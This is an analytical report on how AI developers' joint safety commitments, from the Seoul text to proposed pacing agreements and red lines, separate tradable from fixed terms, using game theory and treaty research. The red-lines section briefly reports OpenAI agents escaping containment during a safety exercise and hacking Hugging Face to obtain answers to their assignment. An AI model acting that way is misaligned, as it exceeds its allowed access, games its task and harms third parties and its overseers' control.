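# Multi-party AI safety commitments: which obligations can be traded and which must be fixed

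## What multi-party safety commitments are, and the Seoul text as an example

A multi-party AI safety commitment is a promise by several developers, or by one developer on condition that others match it, about how they will build, test or release AI systems. Most of the parties are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies have signed several such commitments, usually with a government as host. Some terms are fixed, meaning that they bind every party alike and can be changed only through a procedure that covers all the parties. Others are tradable, meaning that they can differ between companies or be given up in exchange for something else. The drafters seldom label terms as fixed or tradable, so readers have to work it out clause by clause.

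"Frontier" is a relative term, and drafters have defined it differently. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of company pledges, applies its model-specific clauses only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that only caught up with GPT-4 had no obligations under those clauses. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) cover models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company that catches up is covered. Companies can also sign without being at the frontier. Samsung Electronics and IBM are on the Seoul list, and Nvidia, principally a hardware developer, joined it later, as MLex (2025) reported.

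### Four kinds of promise

These promises fall into four kinds, depending on what happens to one company's duty when another company breaks its own. This division is for analysis; none of the agreements uses it.

A company's own safety policy doesn't depend on anyone else. For example, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the risk level it calls "critical" until it can build better controls. OpenAI wrote that rule and can rewrite it. If a rival abandons a similar rule, OpenAI's still applies, at least on paper.

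In a parallel pledge, several companies sign the same text, but each carries out its commitments separately. If one company defaults, the others' obligations stay the same, and they can only complain about the breach. The Seoul text is a parallel pledge, although people commonly call it an agreement.

A promise conditional on rivals takes effect when they match it and lapses when they stop. A hypothetical example is "we will delay release by three months if our four largest competitors do the same". This protects the company from being the only one to slow down, but it also lets any one of the four competitors cancel the promise. A company can also follow a rival without making its own promise conditional. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators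 work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company would adopt them too. A conditional promise would have added that OpenAI's evaluators leave if Anthropic's do.

In a joint agreement, the companies owe their duties to one another or to a common body, and they share a way of judging performance or amending the terms. There are few examples, and the nearest candidate is the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments that six US companies signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

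### Why companies want to promise jointly

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The news site Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Two models from game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) fit the employees' complaint, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, and they call for different sorts of agreement.

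In this example, two labs, A and B, can each hold back or race. The numbers below are illustrative and run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's result first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help here, because each lab gains by breaking it whatever the other does.

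| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each lab now prefers joint restraint to beating a rival that has stopped, perhaps because the winner would have a system it cannot control. A now wants to hold back if B holds back and to race if B races, so a lab will hold back if it is confident that the others will.

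If we treat the numbers as amounts and let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back, then holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 3p + 1 to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Holding back is therefore better for A when p is above one half. If holding back alone were much worse for A, say −4 instead of 1, p would have to exceed 6/7, or about 86 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 2p + 1 for holding back and 2p + 2 for racing, so racing is worth one point more at every value of p.

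A lab's confidence that all its rivals will comply also falls as the number of rivals grows. If a lab is 90 per cent sure that each of seven competitors will comply, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 48 per cent sure that all seven will.

In an assurance game, an agreement therefore has to use disclosure and inspection to give each lab confidence that the others will show restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also has to change the payoffs. If a fine or lost customers take more than one point from a lab that races against a restrained rival, its payoff falls from 4 to below the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game.

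The Axios headline suggests more certainty about which game the labs are in than the evidence supports. Axios describes a world that is safer if everyone slows together and punishing for whoever slows alone, which is true in both tables. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which also fits both. The games differ in what a lab would do if it knew that its rivals had stopped, and neither statement addresses that. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, came closer to addressing it. He wrote on the letter's website that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, which matters in an assurance game but very little in a prisoner's dilemma.

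Signatures are weak evidence of which game the labs are in, since a lab in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers joint restraint to a joint race and could sign sincerely. Conduct is slightly better evidence. Altman said that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, so at least one lab has held back alone. But one pause after an accident doesn't show much, and different labs may have different preferences. Nolan reports that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Such guidance would help in either game.

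### What the White House pledges left open

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made an early attempt at common terms in July 2023. The seven companies made eight pledges, including to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They intended the pledges to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

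The list set no conditions under which a company had to hold back a model. Ee and O'Brien pointed out soon afterwards, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A signatory could test a model, find something alarming, publish the finding and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

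### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Ten months later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a text with such a rule. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. The preamble repeats the substance of all eight White House pledges, in the same order. The new material is in paragraphs I to VIII, which the table divides into duties that all signatories share and matters that each decides for itself. This division is part of this report's analysis and does not come from the signatories.

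| Part of the text | What every signatory must do | What each settles for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France | The contents of the framework |
| I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment | When assessment before and during training is "appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them | Where the thresholds lie and what they measure |
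| III | Explain how it will keep risk within the thresholds | The choice of safeguards |
| IV | Set out a procedure for models that reach a threshold; not develop or deploy a model whose risk it cannot keep below them | The finding that the remaining risk is low enough |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | Assign responsibilities and resources | The internal structure |
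| VII | Report publicly on how it carries out the commitments | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and adherence | Whether they take part at all |

Paragraph IV contains the strictest commitment. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk below the thresholds. This covers development as well as release, and goes well beyond what anyone had signed in 2023.

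Its content, though, comes from paragraph II, where each company sets its own threshold. Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that gives a novice any measurable help in making a pathogen, and another sets it at a model that can guide a novice through the whole process. Both then build the same model, which gives some help but not enough to guide a novice through the whole process, and neither can find a safeguard that works. The first company must stop but the second may release the model, and both have kept to the wording of the Seoul commitments.

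The companies accepted some limits on this freedom. They should take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", explain how they arrived at the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. These rules cover how a company chooses a threshold but don't limit how high it can be. The company that sets the threshold also judges whether its model has breached it and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

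There is a case for letting companies set their own thresholds, as the Seoul text does. The signatories cite the "evolving state of the science", and a common number written in 2024 might have been wrong by 2025. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, defends voluntary commitments as a flexible way to bring companies in and create a floor for later consensus, without replacing regulation. But a floor requires a minimum that is the same for every company. Singer also describes the Seoul text as focused on "redlines", by which he means the thresholds that companies identify for themselves. The text contains no red lines in the stricter sense of acts or systems that all the parties rule out whatever the benefit.

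Under the Seoul text, signatories' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to its three broad outcomes "may evolve in the future", provided that the signatories are open about the change and publish their reasons. A company doesn't need anyone's consent to change its approach, and it doesn't have to give notice beforehand.

On a narrow reading, a company may change how it carries out paragraph IV but not whether it does. The wording also supports a broader reading, under which a company could drop the paragraph's stopping rule, because the brackets cover all eight paragraphs and the outcome listed above that rule is only that organisations "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". The text does not settle which reading is correct. Under either one, a company may move its own thresholds, which is enough to weaken paragraph IV without changing its wording.

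The Seoul text also does not make one signatory's duty depend on another's conduct. It does not let a company suspend its commitments because a competitor has ignored them, or give any company a right to inspect or penalise a competitor. The text still does some good in an assurance game, because each lab can read in its rivals' frameworks where they say they will stop, but it does almost nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

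### From separate thresholds to a common pace

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's six Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (2024). The companies promise red-teaming before a model is released or updated, data security, transparency and safety research. They also promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but not to withhold a model that falls short of one. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the commitments because some of the wording is so similar. He suggests that the Chinese version may include less about lines companies should not cross because Beijing wants AI-led growth. The pledge may still matter more than its wording suggests, because the alliance works under the guidance of China's industry ministry and its earlier recommendations formed the groundwork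 for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

By 2026 the debate had shifted from thresholds to the speed of development. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and the letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Its signatories ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They promise nothing themselves, so the letter is not a commitment of any of the four kinds. They also agree on little beyond the request. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory from Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because having a plan is better than reacting to a crisis in panic.

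OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post by thezvi, uses headcounts from LinkedIn to put the share of employees who signed at 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google DeepMind. It also notes the absence of xAI.

In September, Amodei (2026) turned the request into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the plan's three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress among companies in democratic countries, then coordination between governments worldwide. A company can take the first step alone. Unlike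 the Seoul commitments, the second step has to be a conditional promise or a joint agreement, because a limit that each company sets for itself gives its rivals no assurance. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

Companies have also continued to sign looser texts. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements that grew out of a meeting convened by King Charles III. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles are meant to frame human values and limits, not to prescribe a regulatory system. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, could not establish whether they bind anyone.

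## How to tell a tradable term from a fixed one

Amodei's proposal for common limits would have rival companies negotiate, and negotiators usually reach agreement by trading. One company gives way on a clause it cares little about and gets something it values more. Economists have studied such exchanges since the 1970s, mostly in talks between governments, and legal scholars have asked why the law forbids some of them. This literature is about tariffs, missiles, pollution and land, so applying it to AI clauses is this report's own analysis, and the numbers in the examples about labs are illustrative.

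### Trading one clause for another

Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett, writing in *International Organization* (1979), gave an economic account of issue linkage, the joining of separate questions in one bargain so that each party gives way where it loses least by doing so. They noted that most well-known attempts at linkage came from countries trying to use their strength on one issue to gain on another, but argued that linkage could also leave both sides better off. Willett (1980), in *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations*, added that this is most useful when the parties cannot simply pay each other and the issues have "offsetting distributional patterns", so that each side loses on one and gains on another.

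Suppose labs A and B are considering two clauses. One sets a waiting period before a lab may use a new model to help build its successors. The other requires labs to publish their safety results. Each clause would burden one lab more than the other.

| Clause | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 2 | 6 |
| Publication of safety results | 6 | 2 |

Each time a lab accepts a clause, the other lab gains 4 and people outside both labs gain 3.

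If the labs negotiate the waiting period by itself, B will refuse it. With both labs bound by it, A would gain 2 (it gives up 2 and receives 4), but B would lose 2 (it gives up 6 and receives 4). The positions are reversed for publication, so A will refuse that. If the labs negotiate the two clauses together, A can accept the waiting period while B accepts publication. A deal is then possible because each lab gives up 2 and receives 4.

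They could also both accept both clauses, but then each lab pays 8 and receives 8.

| Outcome | A | B | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each lab accepts only its cheap clause | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Both labs accept both clauses | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The labs prefer the trade because each gains 2. Outsiders get 6 instead of 12, so the total falls from 12 to 10. The labs left outsiders out of their calculations, though neither lab cheated or miscalculated its own gain.

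Let *c* be the loss to the lab that accepts a clause, *b* the other lab's gain, and *e* the gain to outsiders. Two self-interested labs will drop the clause when *c* is greater than *b*, but dropping it leaves labs and outsiders worse off in total when *c* is less than *b* + *e*. The labs therefore bargain away a clause worth keeping whenever *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *e*. In the example, the burdensome clauses have *c* = 6, which lies between *b* = 4 and *b* + *e* = 7. If outsiders gained only 1 from each acceptance, the upper limit would be 5, and the labs would be right to drop them. Whoever wants to fix a term therefore needs a rough estimate of how much outsiders lose when it is traded, as well as evidence that they lose something.

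Willett saw that a group can cooperate at other people's expense, as in his example of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC. Linkage can also hurt the parties themselves. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding issues can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy it. Suppose the labs' trade gives each lab a gain of 2, and someone insists on adding a third clause under which each lab loses 5 by complying and gains 2 from the other's compliance. Each lab would then lose 1 overall, so both would reject the package, including the clauses they would otherwise have accepted. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, found that when governments enforce linked agreements by punishing a breach of either one under both, linkage strengthens cooperation on one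 policy at the expense of the other if a government values the two independently.

### Why the law forbids some sales

Lawyers already have a vocabulary for terms that the parties may not trade. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect an entitlement, such as a right to clean air or to a piece of land. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy it without the holder's consent by paying an amount that a court or other public body sets. Under a rule of inalienability, the holder may not sell it.

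The three rules apply fairly directly to clauses between labs. If lab B may release lab A from a waiting period in exchange for something B wants, a property rule protects the clause. If A may skip the waiting period by paying a fixed sum into a common fund, a liability rule protects it. If neither B's consent nor A's payment can excuse A, the clause is inalienable, which is very close to being a fixed term.

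Harm to third parties is one of Calabresi and Melamed's main reasons for inalienability. In their example, Taney wants to sell his land to Chase, a polluter, and the sale would reduce the value of his neighbour Marshall's land. In principle, Marshall could pay Taney not to sell. But many neighbours are in Marshall's position, each would like the others to pay, and organising them costs too much.

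People outside the two labs are in Marshall's position. Compared with the trade, these outsiders gain 6 if both labs accept both clauses, while each lab loses 2. The outsiders could pay each lab 2.5 to accept both, which would leave each lab with 2.5 instead of 2 and the outsiders with 7 instead of 6. Nobody makes the offer, because the outsiders are the general public and have no way to collect the money.

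A government could represent third parties with a liability rule, for example by taxing each lab that drops a clause. Calabresi and Melamed prefer an outright ban in two situations. The first is when the harm is so large that hardly any buyer would pay the tax, so setting up a system to calculate it would be wasteful. The second is when nobody can put an objective price on the harm. Their examples of the second are mostly moral, such as the distress people feel when someone sells himself into slavery, but they accept that other harms may also be too hard to value. The risk from a dangerous AI model could fit either description, depending on the model. The risk from most commercial products fits neither, so a fine or a negotiated exemption would be enough.

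They also give a reason for inalienability that has nothing to do with outsiders. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. A lab might likewise want a clause it cannot buy its way out of in the week before an important release. This works only if the lab agrees to the clause before it knows what it will be tempted to do.

Calabresi and Melamed warn that a ban on a sale always makes somebody richer and somebody else poorer, and that this may be the real motive behind a ban that its supporters defend on other grounds. In the example, A has a commercial interest in arguing that the waiting period is too important to trade, because it costs A only 2 but B 6. B has the same interest in making publication compulsory. A lab's argument for fixing a term is more convincing when the term is expensive for that lab.

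### One exempt lab among five

Some clauses have a second problem, which would exist even if the labs took full account of outsiders. They are weakest-link obligations, meaning that everyone's protection depends on the party that performs them worst. Containing dangerous models is an example, since the public is not much safer if four labs keep their models secure and the fifth loses control of one.

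Suppose five labs each have a 1 per cent chance of a containment failure in a given year, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. The labs then exempt one member from the containment clause in return for a concession elsewhere, and that lab's chance of failure rises to 10 per cent. The chance of at least one failure rises to 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.90), or 13.5 per cent.

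The other four labs cannot make up the difference. Even if they became perfectly safe, the exempt lab would still leave a 10 per cent chance of a failure, about double the original figure. A duty such as funding safety research is different, because one lab can give less if another gives more.

Small trades are still possible. If one lab's risk rises from 1 to 2 per cent and another's falls from 1 per cent to zero, the overall risk stays at 4.9 per cent. The other labs can in principle offset an increase until the weakest lab's risk reaches 4.9 per cent. Beyond that, the overall risk exceeds 4.9 per cent even if every other lab's risk is zero. A containment clause could therefore allow slightly different levels of care as long as it firmly limits the risk from any one lab.

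### Harm that nobody can undo, and terms that nobody can check

Two more tests follow from asking what happens when a trade turns out badly.

If the harm is reversible, the parties can compensate whoever suffered it and drop the arrangement when it comes up for renewal. They can't do this if the harm is irreversible, and the damage may also exceed what the responsible lab could pay. Suppose that dropping a safeguard saves a lab $2 billion and creates a 1 per cent chance of $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the saving isn't worth it. But if the lab has only $100 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $1 billion, and it still expects to gain $1 billion by dropping the safeguard. A liability rule fails here because the lab couldn't pay for the full damage, even though a court could calculate it.

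The other test is whether the parties can check the remaining terms without the one being traded away. In the trade between A and B, A accepts the waiting period and stops publishing its safety results. Suppose those results would have included the date on which A started using its new model to work on the next one. Without them, B can't easily tell whether A waited. If B thinks A will comply with probability *q*, the waiting period is worth an expected 4*q* to B rather than 4. B loses 2 in the trade, so it should refuse unless *q* is above one half.

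The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships between the world wars. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites research showing that Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier than announced, and that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Tonnage is a good unit of measurement, but it helps only if parties other than the ship's builder can measure it.

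This test lets labs use different methods of checking, but the parties cannot trade away having some adequate method. For example, an outside assessor with access to A's records could replace the missing publication.

### The marks of a tradable term

A term is suitable for trading when it fails the tests for fixing it. It should be divisible, so that parties can trade part of it without giving up the rest. It should be measurable, so that each party can tell how much the others have given. It should be reversible, so that parties can correct a bad bargain. And it should be replaceable, meaning that effort by another party, or under another clause, gives roughly the same protection.

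A contribution to a shared testing laboratory has all four marks of a tradable term. The parties can count the money and change the shares next year, and a dollar from one company buys as much testing as a dollar from another. Other clauses fit the marks less neatly, as the sorting below suggests. That sorting is analysis and does not come from any existing agreement.

| Clause | Classification | Reason |
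|---|---|---|
| Containment of a model that could cause severe harm if it escaped | Fixed | One failure can harm everyone, permanently |
| Enough access for others to check compliance | Fixed | The other clauses are worth little without it |
| Shares of the cost of joint testing | Tradable | Any company's money does the same work |
| Staff lent to a shared safety project | Tradable | Companies can count them, replace them and recall them |
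| Length of a waiting period | Fixed minimum, tradable above it | Weeks are easy to exchange, but a lab with no waiting period may pull the others back into a race |

Negotiators who decide to fix a term must also choose where to fix it. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that parties who need to coordinate tend to settle on points that stand out to all of them. His example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) was poison gas, where a limit of "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, while everyone understands "no gas". This favors simple lines, such as a complete ban on an act, though a conspicuous line can still be in the wrong place. Where capability rises gradually, as it does in most AI models, there may be no conspicuous place to draw a line.

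Some terms are hard to trade because people find it offensive to be asked to trade them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls an exchange of a sacred value for a secular one, such as a life for money, a taboo trade-off. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to save a sick child or save the hospital money. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child. When he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him for deciding slowly.

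Labs should expect a similar reaction. The public may accept trading one safety measure for another but be outraged by trading a safety measure for market share, even if the second trade does less damage. These reactions can help labs decide how to present a bargain, but they are weak evidence about which terms to fix, because how strongly people feel about a measure can have little to do with how much it protects them.

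### What fixed terms cost

The case made so far for fixing terms depends on the labs signing. In the two-lab example, a fixed package of both clauses gives each lab 0, the same as with no agreement. A small extra cost, such as legal fees, would keep both from signing, and outsiders would then get nothing instead of the 6 they get from the trade.

Labs can also sign an agreement but keep its fixed terms undemanding. Downs and colleagues measured a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had found that states usually comply with treaties and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compared this to a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras that lost most of theirs make no more mistakes at concerts. Those orchestras may have chosen easier music. States can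 likewise choose treaties that require little of them. The SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 per cent between its signing and 1985.

Their model shows why deeper terms are harder to keep. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them, and if one cheats, the other raises its tariffs for a number of periods. The threat of two periods of punishment supports a cut of 5 per cent. Even the threat of permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts deepen. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the general finding that deeper cuts need heavier punishment matters for AI agreements. If labs fix a demanding term and provide no penalty, they will probably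 break it or write it so loosely that nobody can break it. Full compliance with the Seoul commitments would also prove little, since each company sets its own thresholds.

Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some cases fit their theory poorly. The treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic arsenals look deep but had no strong enforcement provisions. They suspect that these treaties were shallower than they seem, because the Soviet system, whose behaviour provides the comparison, was disappearing. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove.

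Environmental economists reached a similar conclusion about participation. Barrett (1994) modelled agreements that no third party can enforce and found that they do little good when many countries share the resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes his prediction as a choice between "broad but shallow" and "deep but narrow" treaties, and says climate negotiations have confirmed it.

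Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that the number of parties who can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. Three countries are too many for some problems, while 200 are few enough for others. So although there are far fewer frontier developers than countries, their small number doesn't guarantee that they can sustain full cooperation.

In other work, Barrett showed that countries will often do better with a broad, shallow treaty that everyone joins than with a narrow, deep one. This argument is especially strong for weakest-link obligations, because a lab outside the agreement is as dangerous as an exempt lab inside it. Suppose a strict containment clause would cut the risk at four labs to 0.5 per cent each but drive away a fifth, whose risk is 10 per cent. The chance of at least one failure would be 11.8 per cent. A looser clause that all five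 accept, with a risk of 2 per cent each, would reduce that chance to 9.6 per cent. The looser clause is better here, even though it leaves the other four labs less safe than the strict one would.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the conflict between how many members a treaty has and how much it requires of them comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. In his model, the conflict disappears when members can set their policies at different levels.

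Waiting periods show the difference between tradable and fixed terms. Suppose five labs are willing to wait at most 12, 10, 8, 4 and 1 weeks. A uniform rule that all five accept can require only 1 week, for a total of 5 lab-weeks. Excluding the two least willing labs allows a rule of 8 weeks for the other three, for a total of 24 lab-weeks. If each lab instead accepts its own maximum, all five can join and the total is 35 lab-weeks, so nobody gains by leaving a lab out.

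Adding up the weeks makes sense only if a long wait at one lab makes up for a short wait at another. If the lab that waits 1 week sets the pace for everyone, the total of 35 is misleading. Gilligan's solution therefore suits replaceable terms but not weakest-link ones. It also takes work to arrange. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that a single agreement wastes incentives by offering the same terms to states with different costs, while tailored bilateral agreements multiply the work of negotiating. The 20 companies that signed the Seoul text would need 190 bilateral agreements to cover every pair.

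Evidence from treaties suggests that some fixed terms deter parties more than others. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 200 environmental treaties and found that specific obligations reduced participation. Monitoring and enforcement provisions did not, and assistance for members and dispute settlement procedures increased it. If labs behave like countries, a fixed duty to allow checks may deter fewer of them from signing than a precise duty to stop at a certain point. However, the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described applies to this finding too, because negotiators may include strong monitoring mainly where they already expect countries to accept it.

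Negotiators could also start with a few willing labs and add others later. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a small coalition that grows over time, and finds that narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that breadth and depth conflict in a group's first agreements, and expect no such conflict in follow-up ones. Starting small seems reasonable for joint research or publication, but for containment it leaves the most worrying labs outside while the coalition grows.

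### A fixed floor with trading above it

The parties can fix a minimum within a clause and bargain over anything above it. This avoids much of the difficulty, which comes from treating a whole clause as either fixed or tradable. It also avoids an odd result Gilligan noticed in models with a single common policy, where the most careful members may relax to the common level and still comply.

Suppose labs A and B from the earlier example can accept half of a clause, with half the loss and half the benefit. A fixed floor requires both labs to accept half of each clause. They may trade the remaining halves, so A accepts the rest of the waiting period and B accepts the rest of publication. A loses 2 from the full waiting period and 3 from half of publication, and gains 6 from B's acceptances, for a net gain of 1. B has the same losses and gains with the clauses swapped, so its net gain is also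 1.

| Outcome | A | B | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade without a floor | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Floor at half, with trade above it | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Both clauses fixed in full | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With the floor, outsiders recover half of what they lost in the trade, and both labs still do better than with no agreement. But the labs would prefer to trade without a floor, so they are unlikely to propose one. The proposal has to come from someone who represents the outsiders, most obviously a government, or from labs that want to commit now so that they can't give in to temptation later.

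World trade rules already combine fixed and tradable terms in roughly this way. Governments bargain over individual tariffs, but under standing principles of nondiscrimination and reciprocity. Staiger (2004), in *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism and the Rules of GATT / WTO*, found that these principles keep a bilateral deal from harming governments that take no part in it. The protection covers other governments in the system, so an equivalent rule among AI companies would protect labs absent from a bargain, but not necessarily the public.

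A floor for a weakest-link obligation has to be high enough to work, and a containment clause at half strength may be nearly useless. The labs can still trade over who pays to meet it. Suppose a containment failure anywhere would cost each of the four careful labs $1 billion. Bringing the fifth lab's risk down from 10 to 1 per cent cuts the chance of a failure by 8.6 percentage points, worth about $86 million to each of them. If the fifth lab can meet the standard for $100 million, the others have good reason to pay, and the treaties that Bernauer and colleagues studied suggest that this kind of help encourages parties to join.

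The fifth lab also has an incentive to say that it needs $300 million. Calabresi and Melamed describe the same behaviour among landowners who hold out for a higher price because they know a town wants their land for a park. Their remedy is to let a public body set the price. For labs, an outside assessor would estimate the actual cost of compliance, and the containment standard would not be negotiable.

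## Shared red lines

A red line is an act or system that the parties rule out regardless of the benefit. It is the strictest kind of fixed term. To make it a workable rule, drafters have to specify which act or outcome they forbid, whom they bind, what evidence would show that someone has crossed the line, and what happens then. This checklist is the report's own analysis, as is the later division of red lines into those on conduct and those on outcomes.

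A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 settles three of the four. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, describes a ban on any person or entity developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Individuals who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

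The summary of the proposed US ban on superintelligence counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary does not specify which humans, how many domains or what test, so it is unclear what evidence would show that a system meets the definition. Read literally, "match" includes a system no better than an ordinary person at a wide range of tasks, which is a much lower bar than the word superintelligence suggests. The two descriptions of the bill also differ on systems that can subvert shutdown commands. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, puts them under the ban, so a company with such a model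 would be committing a crime. Under the summary, the company would remove that ability under the supervision of a new federal agency.

Red lines proposed by scientists leave even more open to interpretation. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western researchers. One of its five red lines is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents plainly acted without instructions to attack. But the statement gives no figure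 for a serious loss and names nobody to decide, so OpenAI and Hugging Face could disagree about whether the agents had crossed the line without either misreading it.

### Conduct and outcomes

Some lines forbid something a developer does, such as running a certain kind of training. Others forbid a result, such as losing control of a model. Suppose five labs are considering one line of each sort:

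- No party will let a model start a training run without an employee's approval.
- No party will lose control of a model.

All five labs could sign the second line immediately. None of them intends to lose control of anything, so none has to cancel a project, and labs that disagree about which methods are dangerous can each believe that their own are safe. The first line would immediately require a lab whose models already start small training runs overnight to reorganise its work, while a lab that never allowed this would not have to change anything.

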